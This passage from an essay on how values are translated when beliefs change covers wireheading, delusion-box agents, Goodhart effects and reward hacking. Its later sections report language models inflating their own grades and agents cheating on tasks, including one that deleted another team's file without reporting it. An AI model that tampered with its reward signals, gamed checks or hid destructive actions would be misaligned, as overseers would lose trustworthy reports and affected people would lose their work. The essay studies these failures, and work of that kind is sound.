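### Wanting a thing and wanting the feeling of having it

People often want a feeling. Someone who takes a hot bath after work wants to feel warm and rested, and would lose little by taking a harmless pill with the same effect. But a father who wants his ill daughter to recover wants her health to change. Her recovery would make him happy, but a pill that made him just as happy while she stayed ill would not give him what he wanted.

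A sceptic might say that the father wants his daughter's recovery only as a means to his own happiness. The English clergyman Joseph Butler answered this kind of scepticism in a sermon on the love of our neighbour, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). He distinguished self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from "particular affections", desires for specific external things such as food, honour or another person's good. A person moved by self-love seeks external things only as means to happiness, whereas a person moved by a particular affection wants the thing itself, whether or not getting it is in their interest.

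Butler argued that the pleasure of getting something presupposes a desire for that thing. We enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. A person who desired only happiness would have no way to become happy, because they would have no other desire to satisfy. So the father's happiness can't be the whole reason he wants his daughter to recover, since he would not be happy about her recovery unless he already wanted it.

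The sceptic could insist that the father still acts from self-love, because the desire and the pleasure are both his. Butler replied that talking this way leaves us without words for the important difference between someone who coolly works out what will benefit them and someone who runs into certain ruin to help a friend or take revenge on an enemy. Both satisfy an inclination of their own, but only the first aims at their own advantage.

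Butler also thought that too much self-love defeats itself, because people who constantly watch their own interests miss enjoyments that others are free to notice. Henry Sidgwick later called this the paradox of hedonism. A villager who goes to the yearly gathering only to become calm may come home less calm than one who goes to see the neighbours. If so, translating "the spirit's favour" into "the pleasure of the spirit's favour" could make the villagers lose some of the pleasure too.

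A drug could make people feel good without satisfying any of their particular affections. Butler held that happiness comes only from satisfying such affections, but people already had reason to doubt this because of opium. His argument is stronger as an account of what people want than as a limit on how they can come to feel good.

### Rats at the pedal

In the 1950s, psychologists seemed to have found a way to deliver pleasure directly. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that electrical stimulation of parts of a rat's brain worked as a reward. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, described how a rat with electrodes in its brain could step on a pedal to turn on a weak current for up to half a second, with no other reward.

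When the current had no rewarding effect, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it was in front of the only opening in the box, and then no more than about five times an hour. When the electrode was in a rewarding part of the brain, they pressed the pedal at least 200 times in the first hour, and up to 7,000 times an hour at the highest rates. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate.

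Olds at first suspected that being shut in a small box might have produced some kind of compulsion, so he had rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. They took over 100 seconds on their first run of the first day, but only 12 seconds on their first run of the fourth, before they had received any stimulation that day. Well-fed rats also crossed an electrified grid for more stimulation, and put up with more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure to eat. In a later experiment, rats that could eat only in the chamber where the stimulation was available worked for the stimulation instead of eating, and starved.

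The effect depended on where the electrode was. In an early experiment that tested 76 sites, rats sought stimulation at 36, avoided it at 11, and did neither at the rest. Some rats with electrodes further forward in the brain seemed to have had enough after a while. One of them pressed the pedal 1,000 times a day, whether it had access for an hour or the whole day.

The experiments measured how hard the rats would work for the current. An animal might work hard for something it doesn't much enjoy, so the results don't show that the current felt wonderful, even though people spoke of the brain's "pleasure centres".

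### "Wanting" and "liking"

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews evidence from addiction research that this can happen. It uses "wanting" for the pull of a reward, or a reminder of it, on an animal, and "liking" for the pleasure of the reward when it arrives. Rats show "liking" in their facial expressions. Like human babies, they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

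Many neuroscientists in the 1980s thought that the brain chemical dopamine caused pleasure, and Berridge expected rats without it to stop enjoying sugar. But rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain areas still licked their lips normally when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, though they never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly without enjoying it more.

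These rats are a problem for Butler, since they seem to enjoy sugar without desiring it. He could reply that by "appetite" he meant a natural fit between a creature and its food, which the rats still had. This would save his claim about food but weaken it, because a natural fit is not a desire. His argument works better in the father's case, since it is hard to see how anyone could be glad of a child's recovery without caring about the child.

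"Wanting" can also differ from what people say they want. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too small to feel, or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often, and insisted that they had tried both equally.

Pleasure seems to depend on much smaller parts of the brain. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018), rats have several "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre, where opioids and some other chemicals can double or triple "liking". Dopamine in the same places increases only "wanting". Berridge suspects that the electrodes of the 1950s and 60s produced a lot of "wanting" and perhaps not much pleasure. When experimenters turned on the current without requiring the rats to do anything for it, many rats started eating, drinking or mating,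 and human patients with similar electrodes had sudden urges to do such things. The current seems to have aroused desire more than it satisfied it.

Another of Berridge's examples shows that an animal's past rewards can be a poor guide to what it values. Rats learnt that when a metal lever appeared, they would get a disgusting mouthful of brine three times as salty as the ocean, and they shrank from the lever. Experimenters then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and licked it, although they had not tasted salt since the shortage began. Anyone going by their past rewards would have expected them to keep away.

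*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* gives a more cautious account, in which wanting normally follows how rewarding a thing is. The exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine or disorders such as addiction. That may well be true of everyday life, but a council that put a drug in the water to raise some measure of reward would be interfering artificially, so it couldn't rely on the normal connection between wanting and reward.

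The council would therefore have to decide what it meant by reward. If it counted how eagerly people came back for more, it might choose a drug that nobody enjoyed, and if it counted pleasure, one that people enjoyed but made no effort to get. Sotala, who describes values as concepts learnt from reward, has to make the same choice.

### The delusion box

In a typical artificial agent, the reward is a number that arrives with the agent's other observations. The agent can therefore wirehead by getting a high number directly, without anybody feeling anything. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one could alter its sensors so that they always report 1.

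Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), represent this possibility with an imaginary device called a delusion box. Everything the agent observes passes through the box. At each step, the agent acts on the world and chooses a program for the box. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace any reward with the maximum of 1.

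The agent doesn't know in advance whether such a box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the argument by comparing two values:

value of using the box ≥ P

value of not using it ≤ rP + (1 − P)

If the box exists, using it yields a reward of 1, and if it doesn't, trying to use it yields at least 0. That gives the first line. An agent that leaves the box alone gets r on average if the box exists. If there is no box, the second line generously allows it the maximum of 1. Using the box is therefore certain to be better once P > rP + (1 − P), which rearranges to

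P > 1/(2 − r)

For an agent with an ordinary reward of 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

| Probability that the box exists | Using it is worth at least | Not using it is worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

An agent that already does well needs to be more certain that the delusion box is there before it will use it. If its ordinary reward r is 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. But the threshold is below 1 whenever r is, and an agent that explores a world containing a delusion box can become almost certain that the box is there.

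The agent may also switch earlier than this, because the second line assumes that a world without a box would be perfect. If the agent expects 0.6 whether or not there is a box, using the box is better as soon as P exceeds 0.6. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, but given them, it is hard to see what would stop such an agent from using the box.

The problem also arises for agents with goals other than reward. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent whose goal is to receive certain observations would use the box too, since it can program the box to supply them. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly would make the box produce something easy to predict. But an agent that wants to learn as much as possible about the world would not use the box all the time, because the box hides the information the agent wants.

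Earlier, de Blanc noted that an agent whose goal refers only to its sensory input never faces an ontological crisis. The drawback, as the delusion box shows, is that the agent can reach such a goal by changing only its own input.

The agent would not necessarily become harmless once it had its reward. Unlike a person on drugs, Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent can still think clearly and see the rest of the world, because it needs to falsify only the reward. Ring and Orseau also consider a version in which the world can rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the best strategy for an agent with a delusion box is the same as for an agent whose only goal is to survive, because the rewards last only as long as its program does.

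*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes a small simulation of wireheading. An agent that could plan six steps ahead explored a grid in search of a square that dispensed rewards. Another square let it modify itself so that every observation would bring the maximum reward. As soon as that square was within six steps, the agent gave up the search and headed for it. Afterwards all its actions were equally rewarding, and it did nothing useful.

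### Valuing the world in the model

Hibbard illustrates his remedy with his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He wants them to be happy, and he judges whether they are from his model of the world rather than from what he sees. Watching a film on television changes what he sees but not his belief that the dogs are happy. A device that showed him false images of happy dogs would only make it harder for him to look after them.

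An artificial agent can work the same way if its utility depends on the world as its model represents it. The agent first learns a model, q, from its history of actions and observations, h. The model usually leaves several possibilities open for what is going on out of sight. If z stands for one of these possibilities, the agent's utility is an average over them, weighted by how probable each one is:

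u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent can see a switch and scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position and 0 otherwise. It can predict the switch on three steps out of four and must guess on the other, so its average score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. It can also overwrite what it sees. If it always did so, it would lose track of the switch and score only 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone.

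Hibbard's agent avoids the box partly because it needs information. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model could stop observing it without losing anything, but it still wouldn't benefit from deceiving itself. Hibbard shows this with examples and does not prove it for every agent of this kind.

A larger difficulty is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learnt its model. Hibbard suggests writing a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", that the agent later tries to match to something in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. This would happen to a machine built to keep the spirit of the spring content. So Hibbard's remedy for wireheading exposes the agent to the ontological crises that reward-seeking agents avoid.

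The agent also needs a reasonably accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this limitation on the grounds that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

Everitt and Hutter add that a utility function can refer to the world and still recommend wireheading, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. Let u′(s) be the reward that a state s deserves, and let d_s be whatever the sensors in that state do to the reward on its way to the agent. We can then define a utility function by

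u(s) = d_s(u′(s))

This function gives the highest utility to any state in which the sensor is stuck at 1. An agent with it can understand that the sensor is broken and still prefer to keep it that way. Hibbard's remedy therefore works only if the utility function does not depend on the state of the sensors.

### Reward as evidence about value

Rewarding an agent when it does well is much easier than writing down a utility function for something as vague as human happiness. Everitt and Hutter try to keep this advantage in what they call value reinforcement learning. Their agent treats each reward as evidence about the true utility function, not as something to maximize. It assumes that such a function exists and starts with a probability for each candidate. They compare the two kinds of agent to people facing Nozick's experience machine, where an agent that maximizes reward would plug in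 and one that maximizes utility in the world would not.

Treating reward as evidence isn't enough by itself, because an agent can fake evidence. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that is unsure whether it should win or lose. It has two candidate utility functions:

| | Probability | Utility of a neutral position | Utility of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
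| Losing is good (false) | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the program deliberately loses and sets its sensor to report 1. Only the second function gives losing a utility of 1, so the program will conclude that losing is good and that it has achieved a utility of 1, compared with 0 for a neutral position. It therefore plans to lose and deceive itself about whether that was right. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without further restrictions, an agent of this kind values its actions exactly as an ordinary reward-maximizer would.

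Their solution is to let the agent take only actions that pass a consistency test. The agent predicts its reward in two ways, first from its knowledge of how the world works, including its sensors, and then from its present beliefs about what is valuable. An action passes only if the two predictions agree in every state it might lead to. The plan to fix the sensor fails the test because the program might still lose. In that state, the first prediction is a reward of 1 for certain, but the second gives that reward a probability of only 1/3.

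The program now has to evaluate losing by its present beliefs, which give losing a value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. A neutral position is worth 0, so the program no longer chooses to lose. It can still learn from accurate rewards. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change your belief about whether you have any, but deciding to look should not. The wireheading program is like someone who opens the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

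They also tried the idea in a toy world with 20 states. In some states, the sensor reversed the reward or always reported the best or worst value. The ordinary agent always chose a state where the sensor reported the maximum of 3. Under most settings, only actions leading to states with a working sensor passed the test, so the new agent chose among those.

A sensor can pass the test and still be inaccurate. In the chess example, one that always reported 0 would pass, although the agent would have no incentive to choose it. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for later work. Designers also need starting beliefs about value that agree with the agent's predictions whenever its sensors work. They can get these by finding a few situations in which the sensors are known to work, and two were enough in the toy world.

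Everitt and Hutter also leave open the problem of ontology identification, which is how to connect an agent's values to its model of the world. This matters here because a natural way of dealing with an ontological crisis would disable both remedies.

### Valuing whatever produced the reward

Suppose the villagers had built a machine to keep the spirit content. The elders sent the machine a reward whenever they thought the spirit was pleased, usually when the water was clean and nobody was quarrelling. The machine then learns that there is no spirit. Nothing in its model matches its goal, so it translates "the spirit is content" into "whatever produced the reward".

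Many things could count as what produced the reward. Clean water and good company put the elders in a good mood, the elders sent the signal, and the signal moved the machine's sensor. If the machine settles on clean water and good company, it will go on doing roughly what the villagers wanted. But it will need some reason to choose them over the later steps, and the reward doesn't supply one, because the sensor was involved every time as well.

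An optimizer has a reason to choose the sensor, because clean water brings a reward only by changing the sensor's reading, and the machine can change the reading without cleaning the water. If the machine's new value is just that the sensor reads 1, it has the utility function that Everitt and Hutter warned about, u(s) = d_s(u′(s)). Hibbard's remedy no longer helps, because the machine can have a perfect model of the village, in which the pool is filthy and the sensor is jammed, and still count this as complete success.

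The consistency test fails too. It caught the chess program because the value the program expected differed from the reward it predicted a jammed sensor would report. After the translation, the machine treats whatever the sensor reports as the true value, so the two predictions agree however it tampers with the sensor, and every action passes. The reward is also no longer evidence of the true value, because it can't be wrong. Before the translation, a reward of 1 beside a filthy pool could have been a mistake.

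Hibbard proved that, under certain assumptions, his agents would not choose to change their utility functions, because they would judge the change by their existing values. The proof doesn't protect the machine, which no longer uses its old utility function to judge how good anything is. Sotala wanted rewards to depend on the agent's model of the world for the same reason. That condition needs to exclude the agent's own sensors, or the machine could satisfy it by modelling them correctly.

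Taking the sedative is the corresponding mistake for people. The spirit's supposed favour pleased the villagers, and they can ask what else would please them. But their pleasure, like the machine's reward, was partly a sign that something they cared about was going well. If they redefine what they cared about as the pleasure itself, they can no longer use it to notice when something is wrong.

### Models that set their own scores

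Ring and Orseau's agent has to discover that a delusion box exists. If developers let an agent grade its own work and reward it according to the grade, the agent is certain to have such a box and doesn't need to discover it. Giving itself full marks then earns more reward than any honest strategy that would earn less than full marks.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested this arrangement with two language models on three tasks. When a model's grade for itself determines its reward, giving itself a high grade is strictly better than making an honest attempt at the task. The models inflated their grades only when they had an explicit incentive to do so. Both models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A larger model might not inflate its grades, or might do so in ways that are harder to notice.

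This result suggests keeping a model's opinion of its own work out of its reward. But according to the study, this precaution may not be enough for more capable models, which could inflate the grades they give themselves for other reasons, such as to win people's trust or to influence whether a company deploys them.

Altering a score, unlike cheating on the task itself, leaves the work unchanged. An agent may alter its score because it values only a high score, or because the score will help it get something else. Only the first is wireheading in the strict sense, and the alteration alone doesn't show which motive the agent had. Similarly, a councillor who falsifies the survey of calm may have come to care only about the figure, or may just want to stay on the council.

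## Proxy signals as the substitute: Goodhart effects

A council that honestly wants people to be calm needs some way to tell whether a plan has calmed them, and whatever it uses can lose its connection with calm even if nobody falsifies anything. The problem therefore remains even if the council refuses to falsify the survey, which may seem the easiest substitute to reject because it wouldn't change how anybody feels.

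### Why a role needs signs

The council can't observe calm directly, but it can ask people how they feel, count smiles at the yearly gathering, or count complaints. These are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the council cares about. They were probably good proxies in the past, because people who had just told the spirit their troubles smiled more and complained less.

Even if the council left the signs out and described the role as "whatever keeps people calm", it would still need smiles, complaints and answers to questions to judge whether a proposed plan fits that description. A machine would have the same difficulty. In the formula V′(y) = g(r(y)), the value of a candidate y depends on what y really does, but the machine can only estimate r(y) from signs.

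A signal that helps us learn how people feel may still be a bad basis for choosing what to do. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They describe four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

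### The four variants in the village

Suppose the council tries twelve plans for a month each and adopts the one with the best survey result. Each result depends partly on the plan and partly on luck, such as the weather and the harvest. The winner is probably a good plan that also had a lucky month, so it will probably do less well next year. This is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this.

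Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes the proxy beyond the range in which people observed its connection with the goal. The village may have had between ten and forty complaints a year, with fewer in the happier years. A plan that produces no complaints is outside that range, and the villagers may be silent because they are afraid of the council. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post that the 2018 paper expands, illustrates this with basketball. Tall people tend to be better at the game, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk.

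In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't change the goal. If contented villagers sing on their way to the spring, singing is a good sign of contentment. But if the council pays people to sing, it will get more singing but no more contentment. Falsifying the survey is the simplest case, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, causal Goodhart disappears if people use the proxy only to choose among situations and don't intervene to change it. So the council could still use singing to compare ordinary days, as long as it paid nobody to sing.

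*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a similar example from programming. Good programmers tend to write tests for their code, so a program with many tests is usually a good program. A language model that is told to add tests can write ones that pass without improving the program.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with a different goal. A sedative pedlar who knows that the council relies on the survey could propose only mixtures that make people give cheerful answers. The council would then choose the best of his proposals and believe it had found the best way to calm people. The council can also create its own adversaries. If it gives free firewood to the calmest street, people will report being calm to get the firewood. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to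 collect the reward.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second point matters for the substitutability objection because regressional Goodhart on its own leaves the village with a good plan that is less good than it looked, while the other variants can leave it with frightened people, paid singers or a sedative.

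### How much a high score overstates

The regressional case has a simple formula. Let V be a plan's true value and U its score on the proxy, both measured from the average plan, so that an average plan has V = 0. The score is the true value plus an error:

U = V + E

Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero, and let σV² and σE² be their variances. Then the expected true value of a plan that scores u is

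E[V | U = u] = u · σV² / (σV² + σE²)

To see why, let b = σV² / (σV² + σE²). The covariance between the score U and V − bU, where V is the true value, is σV² − b(σV² + σE²), which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so V − bU averages zero whatever the score is. The expected value of V given the score is therefore b times the score.

If the true value and the error have equal variance, b is 1/2, and a plan that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2 and an expected error of 2. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, a plan with the same score has an expected true value of only 1.

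In this model, a higher survey score means a higher expected true value, however inaccurate the survey is. The council should therefore still choose the plan with the highest score, but expect less from it than the score suggests. When the variances are equal, for example, a score of 6 corresponds to an expected true value of 3. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends using a second proxy with independent errors to estimate how good the chosen plan is.

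The score does become less useful for comparing the best plans. If both variances are 1, the correlation between score and true value is about 0.71 across all plans, but only about 0.27 among plans that score above 4. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) proved that this correlation goes to zero as the threshold rises, even though the average true value keeps growing. They call this benign Goodhart.

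### When a few errors are enormous

The result depends on large errors being very rare. Under a normal distribution, the probability of an error falls extremely fast with its size. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential function, so huge errors are more common. Height is roughly normally distributed, while wealth is heavy-tailed. If two people's heights add up to an unusually large total, both are probably tall, but if two people own a billion dollars between them, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

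A very high score is the sum of true value and error. If the error has the heavier tail, the score is probably high because of one enormous error, so it is almost no evidence of high true value. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the options scoring above it falls toward the average of all options. In the limit, choosing by score is no better on average than choosing at random. If the error instead has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value above the threshold grows without limit.

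An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen to the council. Suppose the plans' true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the survey is perfectly accurate for all but one plan in 10,000, which involves some trick that adds 10 to its score.

| Plans scoring at least | Share that use the trick | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.36 |
| 3 | 7% | 3.06 |
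| 4 | 76% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.01 |

Being more selective helps at first. But among plans that score above about 3.7, tricks outnumber honest plans, and a council that insists on a score of 5 will almost certainly choose a trick. (This error isn't heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because it never exceeds 10, but it has the same effect over this range.)

Kwa and colleagues studied how companies train language models on human feedback. A reward model, which learns from people's judgements, scores the language model's answers, and training adjusts the language model to score higher. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed error, a language model could raise its average reward without limit, and with almost no penalty, by very occasionally giving an answer with an enormous score. Its answers would be no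 more useful on average than the original model's. The two reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, although one test was ambiguous. They warned that future reward models might have heavy tails, and that error and true value are probably not independent in practice.

### Results since 2024

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimizing the proxy further is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Harm can occur even with independent errors if they follow a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution, with a thicker tail than the goal's. For such cases, they suggest a rule of thumb that if the proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half of the options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99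 the limit is the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, which few surveys of anyone's feelings could reach.

Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. In one of their examples, the largest errors tend to occur where the true value is lowest, so selecting for a high score drives the true value towards its minimum. Surprisingly, the true value approaches that minimum faster when the error has a lighter tail. The sedative could work the same way. The villagers who drink the most untreated water also take the most sedative, so the sickest may report being the calmest.

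There is also encouraging evidence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons between answers and measured how much optimizing against them improved the answers. The improvement was roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far optimization has moved the model from its starting point. This formula fitted their results very well. They concluded that optimizing a reward model resembles choosing the best of many independent normal variables with noisy feedback, which is the milder kind of problem. They also advise increasing K only in line with log M, because optimizing beyond what the data supports risks making the answers worse. By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the possible improvement by only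 about 41%. (A larger reward model stood in for human judgement in these tests, so the "true" quality was itself a proxy.)

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly concludes that a proxy's past correlation with a goal doesn't show that maximizing the proxy will maximize the goal, but that not every proxy becomes harmful and stronger optimization doesn't always make things worse. The effect of optimizing a proxy depends on the measure, the available options and the environment.

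### From "make us smile" to "make us happy"

Replacing a failed proxy with the purpose behind it can also fail. Pärnpuu retells a series of examples of this from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone who wants a superintelligent machine to increase human happiness tells it to make us smile, and the machine paralyses our facial muscles into constant smiles. The person then says "Make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles", and the machine stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. Finally the person states the real purpose, to make us happy, and the machine uses electrodes to stimulate the parts of our brains that make us feel good.

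Like the dopamine drip, these are cases of what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, since the machine satisfies the criteria of its goal but violates its designers' intentions. His examples connect Goodhart effects with the substitutability objection. The paralysed face is a failed proxy, because a smile is only a sign of happiness. But if the electrodes do make people feel happy, the machine has achieved the purpose it was given, not just a proxy for it. People would still object, for the same reasons they might refuse the sedative.

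Moving to a deeper purpose therefore rules out the frozen smiles, since a paralysed face doesn't make a person happy. But the machine still has to recognise happiness by some sign, such as activity in a part of the brain, and that sign can fail too. The purpose may also leave out something that people wanted along with happiness, such as having something to be happy about.

The council could go deeper and define the spirit's role as giving the villagers whatever they truly value. No unwanted substitute could fill that role, but the definition doesn't help the council choose a plan, because the council was trying to discover what the villagers value in the first place. Smiles are easy to count but a poor guide to what matters, and the purposes closest to what matters are the hardest to check.

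Another approach is to keep adding exceptions, as in Bostrom's second instruction. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a reason to doubt that this can work for a very capable machine. They consider an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. Under conditions they argue are natural for complex environments, the result is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want, whether as written rules or as examples of human choices.

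Under the same conditions, an incompetent agent is safe. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over, whereas a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results. This fits the earlier table, in which a moderately selective council did better than a careless or very demanding one.

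### Does translating by function add to the risk?

Every practical goal is imperfect, so Goodhart effects are an objection to function-based translation in particular only if it makes them worse. There are two reasons to think it does.

Keeping a value by its function widens the search. While the villagers believed in the spirit, they were trying to please one being in customary ways. Once they accept anything that fills the spirit's role, they have many more options, and some of these may be tricks. If one plan in 10,000 is a trick, a council that compares ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. A machine that compares 10,000 plans has a 63% chance, and because it chooses the highest-scoring plan, it will probably choose any trick it finds.

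The other reason is that the signs come from the old environment. In the old village, calm people usually had clean water because the belief in the spirit produced both. Without the belief, people can easily have one without the other, so a council that relies on calm as a sign that all is well would be relying on a connection that the discovery has broken. A better world model also brings new options, since people who learn enough chemistry to stop believing in the spirit may also learn to make sedatives.

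This is a version of a general problem with learned proxies. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimization pushes language models towards outputs that were rare in the data used to learn the reward, where the reward is least reliable. A change of world model can put an agent in unfamiliar conditions even before it starts to optimize.

A defender can reply that a literal translation isn't safe either. If the villagers keep the goal of a contented spirit, no possible future satisfies it, so it gives them no reason to prefer clean water to a poisoned pool. Pärnpuu's witch-hunting machine killed people by following its goal literally, and only its separate measure of disease could show that the killings were useless. The villagers also relied on signs before the discovery, since they judged the spirit's mood by the water, and a dishonest priest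 could have used this to deceive them.

Knowing the purpose of a request can also help rule out absurd readings. If a helper is asked for smiles and knows that the person wants happiness, it has a good reason not to paralyse anyone's face. It doesn't need an exact measure of happiness, because it only has to notice that the paralysed people are miserable. Pärnpuu also treats perverse instantiation as a separate problem from ontological change, since any goal that fails to capture its author's whole intention can be perversely instantiated.

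The defender is right that the alternative is also imperfect, and function-based translation will often do better than a literal one. But it still seems to add some risk when the goal changes. People have usually had time to discover the worst faults of an old goal, at least under ordinary conditions. A newly translated goal has no such history, and the agent that adopts it has just become better at finding ways to achieve it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends testing a proxy under the selection pressures it will face, which the villagers can't do by looking at records from the time of the spirit.

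### How often current models cheat

AI agents already face a simple version of this problem whenever an automatic check decides whether they have completed a task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Such an agent has found a substitute that fills the role as the check defines it.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's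 Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Faisal describes an agent that was instructed to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Deleting the file freed up space, so it filled the role that the instruction named. But anyone who gave that instruction would also have wanted the other team to keep its work.

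These rates show that substitution happens outside thought experiments, but also that it isn't inevitable, since one of the strongest public models cheated least. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier work in which more capable agents often exploited badly specified rewards, getting a higher score and a lower true reward than weaker agents. But the UK's AI Security Institute found no connection between capability and cheating in its own tests, according to CyberScoop, and its researchers suspect that training methods are responsible. A capable agent can find more substitutes, but its training affects whether it uses them.

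A low rate is less reassuring when agents work in groups. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026). When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% of agents cheated too. So one agent finding a bad substitute may be enough, because the others can copy it.

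The figures also depend on how people look for cheating. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that its counts reflect what its current transcript-review tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. A cheating rate is itself a proxy for trustworthiness, so developers who trained their models to lower it could produce another Goodhart effect. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes such training harder.

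The main limitation of these tests for the translation of values is that Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, so they knew what each task was for and which shortcuts defeated its purpose. Nobody knows this about the spirit's favour. The agents also didn't have to revise their picture of the world halfway through a task, so the tests provide no direct evidence about what an agent would do if it discovered that something it valued didn't exist.

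A cheating rate also doesn't show whether an agent misunderstood a task or understood it and took the shortcut anyway, and only a misunderstanding resembles a bad translation. CyberScoop reports that when users in the UK institute's tests challenged the models about breaking the rules, the models said it was wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood what the user wanted, but others may have just been defending what they had done.

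## Describing the role so that bad substitutes fail

Describing the spirit's role more carefully can rule out the sedative, the simulated spirit and the falsified survey, but a description can become so careful that nothing fits it.

### Too coarse and too fine

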